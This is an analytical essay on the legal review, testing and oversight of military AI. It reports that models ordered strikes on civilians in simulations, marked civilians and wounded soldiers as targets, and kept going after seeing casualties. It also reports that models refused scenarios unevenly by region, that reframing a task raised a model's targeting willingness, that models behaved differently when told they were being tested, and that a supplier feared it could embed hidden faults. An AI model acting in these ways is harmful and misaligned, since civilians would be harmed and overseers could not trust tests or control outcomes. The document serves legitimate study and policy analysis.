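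GPT-4o does much better when asked about the law directly. In *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), it correctly answered 95 per cent of 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The other models scored between 81 and 95 per cent. One question is about the limits on an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, and the two wrong options are that any civilian death makes it illegal and that there are no limits. In an experiment summarised in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), GPT-4o also refused more than 98 per cent of openly unlawful requests, such as for advice on attacking civilians. Yet it ordered strikes on civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The prompts and perhaps the versions differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to treat an exam result or a refusal rate as evidence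 of how a model will choose targets.

### Results for newer models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios adapted from wars since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 made a lawful recommendation in 92 per cent of the cases where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. Three large models with openly available weights scored from 76 to 82 per cent.

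Models small enough to run on a laptop did far worse, at 31 to 38.5 per cent, and often approved direct attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. This matters for drones that must work without a radio link, since they can carry only limited computing hardware. Engineers often compress models further to fit, and one of the small models fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent after compression, so an army that tests only the full-size model does not know how the compressed version it fields will perform.

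Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent. Li and colleagues think that most violations happened because the model did not recognise the legal limit, since models that mentioned more of the relevant limits also complied more often. That is plausible, but they scored mentions and compliance from the same answers.

Li and colleagues' scoring method has a more serious weakness. Three experts in military law wrote the checklists, but three language models applied them by majority vote, and all three were also among the models being tested. Li and colleagues checked their method against other ways of using AI judges. Even so, the gap between 92 and 85 per cent is too small to guide the choice of a supplier, though the gap between the large and small models is probably real.

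Refusals were a poor guide to legality. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 per cent, but Claude complied with the law more often. The three commercial models refused the scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent. An officer could therefore lose the tool's help because of where a war is taking place.

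Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), a November study, tested 14 newer models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). In one exercise, models marking targets in images from a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In another, models reported whether drone images showed people. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then received pictures of the casualties, but most continued the task. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and received pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports.

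The models differed greatly in how willing they were to mark targets. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 6 per cent. When the researchers described the task differently, GPT-6 Astra's figure rose to 92 per cent. These percentages measure willingness to mark targets and cannot be read as rates of unlawful targeting, because some of the images contained soldiers and armoured vehicles that an army could lawfully attack. Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real American military workflows.

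### How far a simulation predicts conduct in the field

Some of these results depend on the set-up. Half the actions on Drinkall's menu were attacks, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. No human officers played the same scenarios, so we can't tell whether they would have ordered fewer civilian strikes. A 2024 experiment compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models in that experiment were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

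A model may give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models in thousands of variations, asking each question five times and shuffling the answer options. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the questions. Choices also depended on which country the model was advising, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating questions, shuffling the options, varying the countries and checking whether the options leave out answers that a model would otherwise give. If a model answers each question in a legal benchmark only once, researchers can't separate its usual behaviour from chance.

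Models also answer differently when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Without that sentence, the chance of success influenced the answers most for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the most influence for 12. Chupilkin concludes that the models' behaviour depended on what they were told about the test, but not that they were being deceptive.

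This could bias a military test in either direction. A model that recognises a safety test may be more careful than it would be in use. But Vals AI's models became less careful when the prompt made the situation seem less real. Drinkall's results may therefore overstate the danger, because a war between six fictional countries doesn't seem very real, while a formal legal exam may understate it. Measuring either error would require observing the same model in use.

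The fielded product will also differ from the model in the benchmark. It may have filters that block any target on a list of hospitals, or extra training that makes it refuse fewer military requests. Officers and lawyers will review its recommendations, although how carefully they do so is a separate problem. The benchmarks can still help a buyer reject a model or find situations that need more testing. If a model recommends bombing a hospital in a simulation, the buyer knows it can make that recommendation and can investigate why. But 30 simulations without a violation are little evidence of how the model will perform over the thousands of decisions in a real campaign.

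Armed forces could get better evidence by running the finished product during exercises without showing its output to the staff. Evaluators would compare the targets it recommended with those approved by officers and their lawyers. Independent lawyers would then examine the differences without knowing which choices came from the software. This would provide the missing comparison with human decisions, and the model would receive the same messages and data as in ordinary work. If the exercise data looked artificial, though, the model might still respond as it would to a test.

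## Legal review and approval before use

Before an army fields the launcher drone, its lawyers have to decide whether it could lawfully be used, even if it did well in tests. In the United States, senior officials may have to approve it too. The lawyers' duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

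The article leaves almost everything else to the state, including who does the review and what evidence they examine. No outside body checks the review's conclusion, and states rarely publish it.

### The steps of a review

Reviewers first have to decide whether the article applies. The protocol does not define "weapon," "means" or "method," but lawyers generally take a weapon to be something that injures people or damages objects, means to include the equipment that makes the weapon work, and a method to be the way forces use it. The article clearly covers the launcher drone, and the review has to include the drone's recognition model, because the drone cannot find a target without it.

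Next, reviewers need to know what use they are judging. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, they should assume the normal use expected at the time of the review, and need not foresee every misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused. A rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. The drone's normal use is less obvious, so someone has to write down which targets it will attack, over what terrain, how long it will fly and whether an operator approves each attack. If the document describes attacks on launchers in open desert, a favourable review does not cover attacks in a city.

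Reviewers then check the weapon against the prohibitions. Some treaties ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and, for states that have joined the relevant treaties, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A drone that lands beside a road and explodes when a person approaches might count as a mine. Article 35 forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. These rules mostly concern the warhead. The model matters more under Article 51(4), which forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. If the drone often mistakes milk tankers for launchers, it may fail this test on a farm road but pass it in a desert with no tankers.

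Proportionality and precautions usually depend on the particular attack, so reviewers of a rifle can leave them to the soldier. This is harder with a drone that attacks 40 minutes after launch without further human approval, because the commander has to judge the expected civilian harm before the drone has found its target. Reviewers therefore need to ask whether that judgement could still be sound when the drone attacks, since a bus may have stopped beside the target by then.

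To review an artillery shell, lawyers mostly need evidence about its range, its accuracy and the wounds it causes. For a drone that uses machine learning, they also need error rates for each kind of terrain and weather, the known gaps in the training data, trials with real operators, and a description of what it does when it loses its radio link. Lawyers cannot produce or interpret most of this alone, so they need help from engineers who did not build the system. If nobody has tested the drone in snow, the reviewers cannot conclude that using it in snow would be lawful.

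Reviewers can still approve a system with conditions. For the drone, they might exclude snow and populated areas, limit flights to ten minutes, require an operator to confirm each target, and approve only the version they examined. These conditions have no effect if they stay in a classified legal memo. Someone has to turn them into orders, training and, where possible, settings that the crew cannot change.

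### Which states carry out reviews

Every party to the protocol has this duty, but only a small minority are publicly known to have a regular procedure for fulfilling it. The Red Cross could name fewer than a dozen in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews. Others have set up procedures since, and some may review weapons without disclosing it.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but its weapons reviews predate Article 36. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, write that it has reviewed weapons for compliance with the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974, and now does so under Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's main policy on buying equipment. Under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, reviewers consider whether a treaty or customary rule bans the weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate.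 The government could drop this policy without breaking a treaty. It would still be bound by the prohibitions, but would lose its method of checking in advance whether a weapon violates them.

Britain treats the review as a treaty obligation. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre advise at several points during a purchase, so the ministry can change a design before it signs the main contract. They also consider how the law is likely to develop, since a weapon may stay in service for decades.

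The American and British legal tests are similar, but the two countries' other controls differ. The United States has a separate senior review for certain autonomous weapons. Britain has published no equivalent, but its AI directive, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence and so applies to target-recommendation tools as well as drones. Britain's standard for weapons that select their own targets, "context-appropriate human involvement", is as open to interpretation as the American one.

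### Whether a targeting tool needs a review

If the army moves the recognition model from the drone to headquarters, where it produces a list of suspected launchers for analysts, the model no longer guides a weapon. Armies use maps, binoculars and spreadsheets to plan attacks without submitting them for weapons review, and a government could reasonably treat the list the same way.

However, unlike a pair of binoculars, the model proposes whom to attack. If analysts depend on it to tell them that a vehicle is a launcher, an error can kill the driver, whether or not the model is in the drone. A 2026 CSIS paper on defining autonomy similarly argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This argument applies more clearly to software that decides than to software that only recommends, but a recommendation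 that nobody has time to question has much the same effect as a decision.

Lawyers could also bring the tool under weapons review as part of a "method of warfare". Attacking vehicles from a machine-ranked list after one analyst has confirmed each entry is arguably a new way of fighting, even if none of the equipment is new. Reviewers would then examine the procedure and the software together. This seems the better reading because the risk comes from the combination, but it is not settled law, and armies do not normally send changes in staff procedure to weapons reviewers.

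Reviewing every program that handles intelligence would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work. A workable rule would cover tools whose output people use in place of their own judgement on a legal question, such as whether someone is a fighter or how many civilians a strike would kill. It would apply to a program that scores the senders of intercepted messages as likely militants, but usually not to one that only translates the messages. The US Air Force has required legal reviews of cyber capabilities since at least 2011, which shows that software can be reviewed.

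### Passing a review and breaking the law

Even a state that reviews such a tool has to assume a rate of use when judging it. Suppose the tool proposes 20 targets a day, two of them wrong, and analysts have a combined ten hours a day to check them, or 30 minutes per target. If the analysts catch nine in ten of the wrong proposals, they approve one wrong target every five days on average.

Headquarters then raises the number of proposals to 200 a day without adding analysts. The analysts now have three minutes for each, and 20 proposals a day are wrong. If rushing makes them catch only three in ten of the wrong ones, they approve 14 wrong targets a day. Ten times as many proposals have led to 70 times as many wrong approvals, although the software has not changed.

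The catch rates here are invented, but reviewers could measure real ones by timing analysts in an exercise. They could then approve the tool on the condition that analysts have at least 30 minutes for each target, which for this team would mean no more than 20 proposals a day. Reviewers can therefore judge a system whose lawfulness depends on speed and scale, as long as they approve it for a stated speed and scale. Reviewers can't predict whether commanders will respect the limit in a crisis. The law also doesn't cap the total number of attacks, since proportionality applies to each attack separately.

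Tools such as Gospel and Lavender could pass a formal legal review. The documents would describe software that combines existing intelligence, analysts who check each result against other sources, and a commander who makes the decision. None of this is inherently indiscriminate, so the reviewers would have little ground to object. Commanders could later lower the score needed to nominate a target, shorten the checks or accept more civilian deaths per strike, and some of the resulting attacks could be unlawful. The partly disputed +972 report on Lavender described such changes. No legal review of either tool is public.

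Defenders of the existing rules can reply that the law is meant to work this way. Passing a review has never made every later use of a weapon lawful. The commander must still verify the target and weigh the harm under customary law or Article 57, and remains responsible for mistakes. Purchasing rules already require testing, and military lawyers already advise on attacks. Before the Pentagon updated its policy in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* similarly argued that autonomous weapons already faced demanding legal, safety and ethical requirements, and that the policy did not need a broad rewrite.

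A favourable review excuses nobody, but the people applying the later rules may not be able to see the problem. An analyst with three minutes per target may not know that the reviewers assumed 30, and the lawyer advising on one strike sees only that strike. The existing rules can be enough if the reviewers' assumptions reach the headquarters that sets the pace, and if someone there must stop or ask for a new review when those assumptions no longer hold. Armed forces could arrange this without a new treaty.

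### Updates that call for a new review

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare. An old missile with a new warhead needs a review because its effects have changed, but a software update that only fixes a spelling mistake on the operator's screen doesn't need one. Retraining a drone's model falls between these cases, since the drone looks the same and has the same purpose but may make different mistakes.

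An overall accuracy score can hide this change. If the old and new versions of the launcher model each get 950 of 1,000 test images right, they could still disagree on as many as 100 images, because their 50 mistakes may be on different ones. The old version might miss 50 half-hidden launchers, while the new one finds those but labels 50 buses as launchers. Their scores would be identical, even though the old version's mistakes would let launchers escape and the new version's could kill bus passengers.

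Testers should therefore compare the versions image by image and send the new one back to the lawyers if it makes more errors that endanger civilians. The lawyers should review some changes even before testing, including adding "infantry" to the target classes, moving the drone from desert to city, lowering the score at which it attacks, and letting it attack unless the operator objects, rather than only after the operator approves. The last two might need only a changed setting, which an engineer could easily treat as routine.

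US policy already has a rule of this kind for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. That list covers the important changes, but the Pentagon has to decide case by case what "substantially" means when retraining slightly shifts all of a model's millions of parameters.

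Time is the main difficulty. Wood and Hamilton point out that armies have good reason to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next. Even small changes to the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. If reviewers begin only when a system is ready to field, any fault they find may also affect every later version already built on it.

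Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO members place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to give advice when the company wants it. Review would then run alongside development. Like the early legal advice that Sari and Evans recommend, this could catch design faults while they are easy to fix. But a company could ignore the advice. Advisers who have worked on a design for two years are also poorly placed to judge it impartially, so other lawyers should make the final decision.

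For frequent updates, reviewers could also approve a plan for changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for AI-based medical devices. The maker describes the permitted changes and how it will test them, and does not need a fresh application for each change that stays within the plan. A military plan might allow retraining on new images of the same launchers if the model marks no more civilian vehicles as launchers than before. Any other change would go back for review. The plan could not sensibly cover a drone that keeps learning during a mission, because nobody would have tested the version that attacks.

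### Approval under Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, adds a policy check to the legal review. A lawful weapon could still fail the policy check, for instance because its software is too easy to hack.

Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every target. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement includes decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Someone who sends a drone for ten minutes into an area known to contain only launchers could meet the standard without seeing the target. The flexibility makes sense for a ship's missile defences, because an incoming missile may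 leave no time for approval.

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon stays within the time and area the commander intended or else stops or requests further instructions, and that testing has been realistic. SOFREP, a military news site, reports that the deputy secretary can bypass either review when the need is urgent. The law-of-war review is a separate requirement.

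There are four exemptions from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage equipment and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only equipment;
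- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

If an operator selects a launcher and the drone steers itself to it, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from both reviews by the three senior officials. If it can also find and attack launchers on its own, it needs both. The exemption is reasonable when the operator has looked carefully at the target. But it also covers a drone whose operator may have accepted 50 suggestions from a list in a few minutes, because it depends on whether a person formally selected each target, not on how carefully they did so.

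Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how well the process works. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, confirmed to FedScoop in *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. That was before the 2023 revision, when the directive was about ten years old. The lack of applicants is weak proof that the process was rigorous, since developers may have kept to exempt designs or had nothing ready to submit, although CSIS took it as perhaps the strongest proof. After the revision, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

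The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons added a flowchart of the decisions officials have to make and a working group to help them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits, and Horowitz told the publication that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks. Its criticism is compatible with Horowitz's account, because the directive was written to control how the Pentagon develops autonomous weapons, while Human Rights Watch wants limits on which ones it may have.

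### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it, and required annual reviews of the directive after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for reliable, controllable systems. The memorandum does not specify whether to keep the senior reviews, the exemptions or the standard of appropriate human judgement.

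No revised directive was public by early December, three months after the deadline. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing what the update should contain, and on 23 September Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 version as current. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it, but outsiders have only the 2023 text until it publishes one.

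Tan thinks the main problem is that people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions without replacing them. CSIS wants a wider definition that includes targeting software, which would only partly close the gap for decision support. If the Pentagon classed a target-recommendation tool as a weapon system but left the exemptions alone, the tool would probably count as semi-autonomous, because an operator still selects the targets. It would have to meet the directive's design and testing requirements, but no senior official would have to review it. To require that review, the new version of the directive would also need a rule for tools that propose targets faster than people can check them.

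The delay matters more because the Pentagon plans to use many more autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets out how the department will create a single headquarters for its drone efforts, with an initial capability by October 2027. Officials are due to talk to Congress by the end of December about special purchasing powers for the command. If the command gets those powers, the directive will have to make clear who submits its weapons for review.

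Congress could also make human control a legal requirement, which a defence secretary could not remove by rewriting a directive. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep authority over lethal force with humans. Such a law's effect on the launcher drone would depend on whether "authority" meant approving each target or approving a mission in which the drone chose its own targets.

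## Changes after fielding and who controls them

A legal review or senior approval applies to one version of a system in a stated use. Within weeks of fielding, the launcher model may be processing images of different terrain, running as a newer version or being used for a task nobody tested it on. The unit using it will notice only some of these changes.

### How a fielded system departs from the tested one

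Distribution shift can occur without any change to the software. If the unit moves from the desert to a snowy town, its operators can see the snow, and they may notice lower scores or find that they reject more alerts. But they will not notice the error when the model gives a milk tanker a score of 0.97 as a launcher and the blurred image looks like one to them too. Conditions can also change while the unit stays in one place. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) note in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

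An enemy can deliberately shift the data a fielded model receives by using decoys or concealment. A unit that strikes a decoy may find out later if another drone films plywood wreckage instead of metal. Successful concealment leaves no such evidence, because the system shows no target whether a field is empty or hides a launcher.

After a model is retrained, the unit using it may see a new version number and a short note on the changes, but not which mistakes the new version makes. Operators who have learned that the old model confuses tankers with launchers will keep double-checking tankers, even if the new one confuses buses with launchers instead. A version with a better average score could therefore lead to worse decisions until operators learn its weaknesses.

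The visibility of a supplier's update depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change the model or its filters while the unit's screen looks the same. If the army holds its own copy, the supplier has to deliver a replacement. Users quickly notice an outright refusal, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did in 2025 when Anthropic's commercial model refused some of its prompts. They are much less likely to notice that a summary has left out one report.

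A new data feed can make a system seem better informed than it is. In the earlier drone survey, an alert was correct about 8 per cent of the time, and agreement between two independent checks raised that to 45 per cent. If the second feed is a copy of the same video under another name, agreement leaves the figure at 8 per cent. The screen shows the unit two sources but does not show that they share an origin. Probasco and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one sensor floods the data stream and both people and software rely on it too heavily.

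Units also put tools to new uses. An intelligence officer may use a language model to summarise reports, and a senior commander may then ask the same tool which targets to strike first. They may not realise that the tool was never tested for prioritising targets, since it answers both requests equally fluently. Headquarters could discover such uses by reading the logs.

### Monitoring without the correct answers

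Before fielding, testers record a baseline for monitoring: how often the system flags objects in each kind of terrain, how its scores are distributed, and how often operators reject its alerts. In use, the system logs each input, the software version, the score, the operator's action and, if known, what the object was. Analysts compare recent logs with the baseline and investigate large differences. Experts also identify a random sample of objects, including some the system did not flag, to check for errors. If errors exceed a limit the commander set in advance, the unit restricts the system or stops using it, and the developer receives the logs. After a repair, testers repeat the relevant trials and record a new baseline.

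Comparing logs reveals some failures more clearly than others. The drone in the earlier example surveyed 10,000 objects, of which 100 were lawful targets, and its detector produced 1,080 alerts. If new terrain doubles the false-alarm rate from 10 to 20 per cent, alerts rise to 2,070, an increase that would be hard to miss. But if the enemy learns to hide half of the targets that the detector used to find, alerts fall only to 1,035. Chance alone would cause a fall that large in about one survey in 15. The same fall would occur if half the targets had left the area, which the commander would welcome.

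To tell these cases apart, someone has to check objects the system did not flag. After the enemy's change, the system would leave 8,965 objects unflagged, including 55 missed targets. Experts who checked 200 of them at random would find no missed target about three times in ten.

War also makes it hard to establish what each object was. The unit usually cannot visit the place, a strike may destroy the evidence, and the two sides often disagree about who was there. People examine what they attacked far more often than what they left alone. Intelligence that would settle the question may take months to arrive, and may reach an office where nobody knows which software was involved. If analysts assess the damage with the same recognition model that raised the alert, they can repeat its mistake.

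Random sampling would at least make the workload manageable. The American campaign against Iran reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Reviewing one strike in 20 would mean 650 cases, enough to measure an error rate of about 10 per cent to within 2.3 percentage points, if reviewers could establish the facts each time. If they could settle only the easy cases, they would probably underestimate the error rate. Even a reliable estimate might not lead to a fix, because the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations. Kane and Chaudhry say its contracts fail to secure the rights.

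### Qualified operators and certified units

Probasco and colleagues propose organising this work much as armed forces already handle safety. A commander would authorise a decision-support system for a particular time, place and context, and could withdraw it as conditions changed. They cite the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's defensive gun that can fire autonomously only in a mode that crews enable under strict conditions.

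Operators would learn to use the system in a classroom and then in practice. Those whose tools support lethal decisions might also have to pass an examination before their commander qualified them for a particular role. The unit would also need certification. Its leaders would frequently or continuously assess whether it could use the system to carry out a commander's intent, and share performance data with data scientists and testers. A responsible-AI officer in the unit, similar to a safety officer, would advise operators and report incidents to a central repository. Probasco and colleagues want the military to publish at least some of those reports.

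Certifying the unit is the most useful of these ideas because it can catch problems that testing the model cannot, such as inexperienced replacements or a faster pace of work. But like everyone else, certifiers would lack the correct answers. The comparison with safety is also limited because a crashed aircraft is obvious, whereas a responsible-AI officer can report that the software mistook a bus for a launcher only if someone discovers the mistake.

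The only adopter Probasco and colleagues name is the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose training programme qualifies and certifies users. Because this is an intelligence agency, its programme doesn't show that any fighting force has adopted continuous certification or put responsible-AI officers in its units. When the paper appeared in April 2025, the Pentagon was still developing its process for recording AI incidents. Its central Responsible AI Office has since lost staff. Congress told the Pentagon to create a governance subcommittee to settle who is accountable for AI oversight, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that it had missed the deadline.

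### A single command for drones

The Pentagon is also planning to change who runs its autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the drone headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a military service. According to Vincent, the two officials planning it report directly to Hegseth and intend to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Creating the command requires a law, but if Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to their memo.

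A single headquarters could improve oversight by warning all the services about a fault that one of them finds, and Congress would know whom to question. But it could also weaken an internal check, because if the same commander buys the drones, sets goals for how fast units receive them and directs their use, staff who want to withdraw a faulty version have to object to their own superior. The independent test office would then matter more, but it has far fewer people than it had in early 2025. The milestones in the memo cover powers, careers and appointments, but not AI testing or monitoring. The command's mission concerns uncrewed systems, so it would probably not oversee decision-support tools such as Maven.

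Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth had already ordered in July that a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems be created. The command would therefore be the second reorganisation of this work in three months.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Neither a unit nor a new command fully controls a model that a company supplies. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has produced the most detailed public record of who controls what. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains much of this record and sets out largely undisputed facts.

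American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed more uses than the commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

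In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February.

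The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even outside their military work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon nevertheless cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

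Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim in the California case. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had no basis for treating it as a potential saboteur. The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

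On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

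On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a supplier can change a model in use

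The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Unrebutted evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic could not. A delivered model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access the copy on the Pentagon's systems. To make changes, the company has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving it for use.

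The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted new version. Government lawyer Eric Hamilton had told the court in March that the company might object to what the Pentagon was doing and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Tests would almost certainly expose a version that refused every targeting request, but they could easily miss one that failed once in 10,000 requests, because ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

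However, tests could miss such a fault in any company's model. In the California case, the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company. The government's best reply is that a supplier with declared objections has a motive to build them into its product. The evidence in that case did not show that Anthropic had done so or planned to.

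### The June memorandum's rules for suppliers

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, applies the Pentagon's concern to every supplier of AI for national security. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can block the use of a system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes this as a ban on "kill switches".

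As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly violated the memorandum's policies, including work done as a subcontractor. They may grant waivers of up to a year, such as for urgent operations or testing, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads the memorandum as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The White House text does not say so directly. Anthropic's contract terms gave it no technical means of preventing use. But an agency could argue that a contractual ban also prevents use, and the phrase "pattern of conduct" gives the agency wide discretion.

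The rule against unapproved changes is sensible because it keeps a supplier from silently replacing the version that testers examined. However, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault also cannot disable the system on its own and has to persuade the agency to act. The memorandum doesn't require suppliers to report faults or set a deadline for agencies to respond. It defines "AI incident response", but the published text never uses the term again. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may use it.

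### Who should set the limits

The main argument for letting the government set these limits is accountability, since voters can remove a president and courts martial can punish officers, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He does not accept that it may become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

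Such a veto would be most dangerous in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Anthropic denies wanting to approve operations. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, said under oath that the company had offered contract language disclaiming any right to veto lawful operational decisions.

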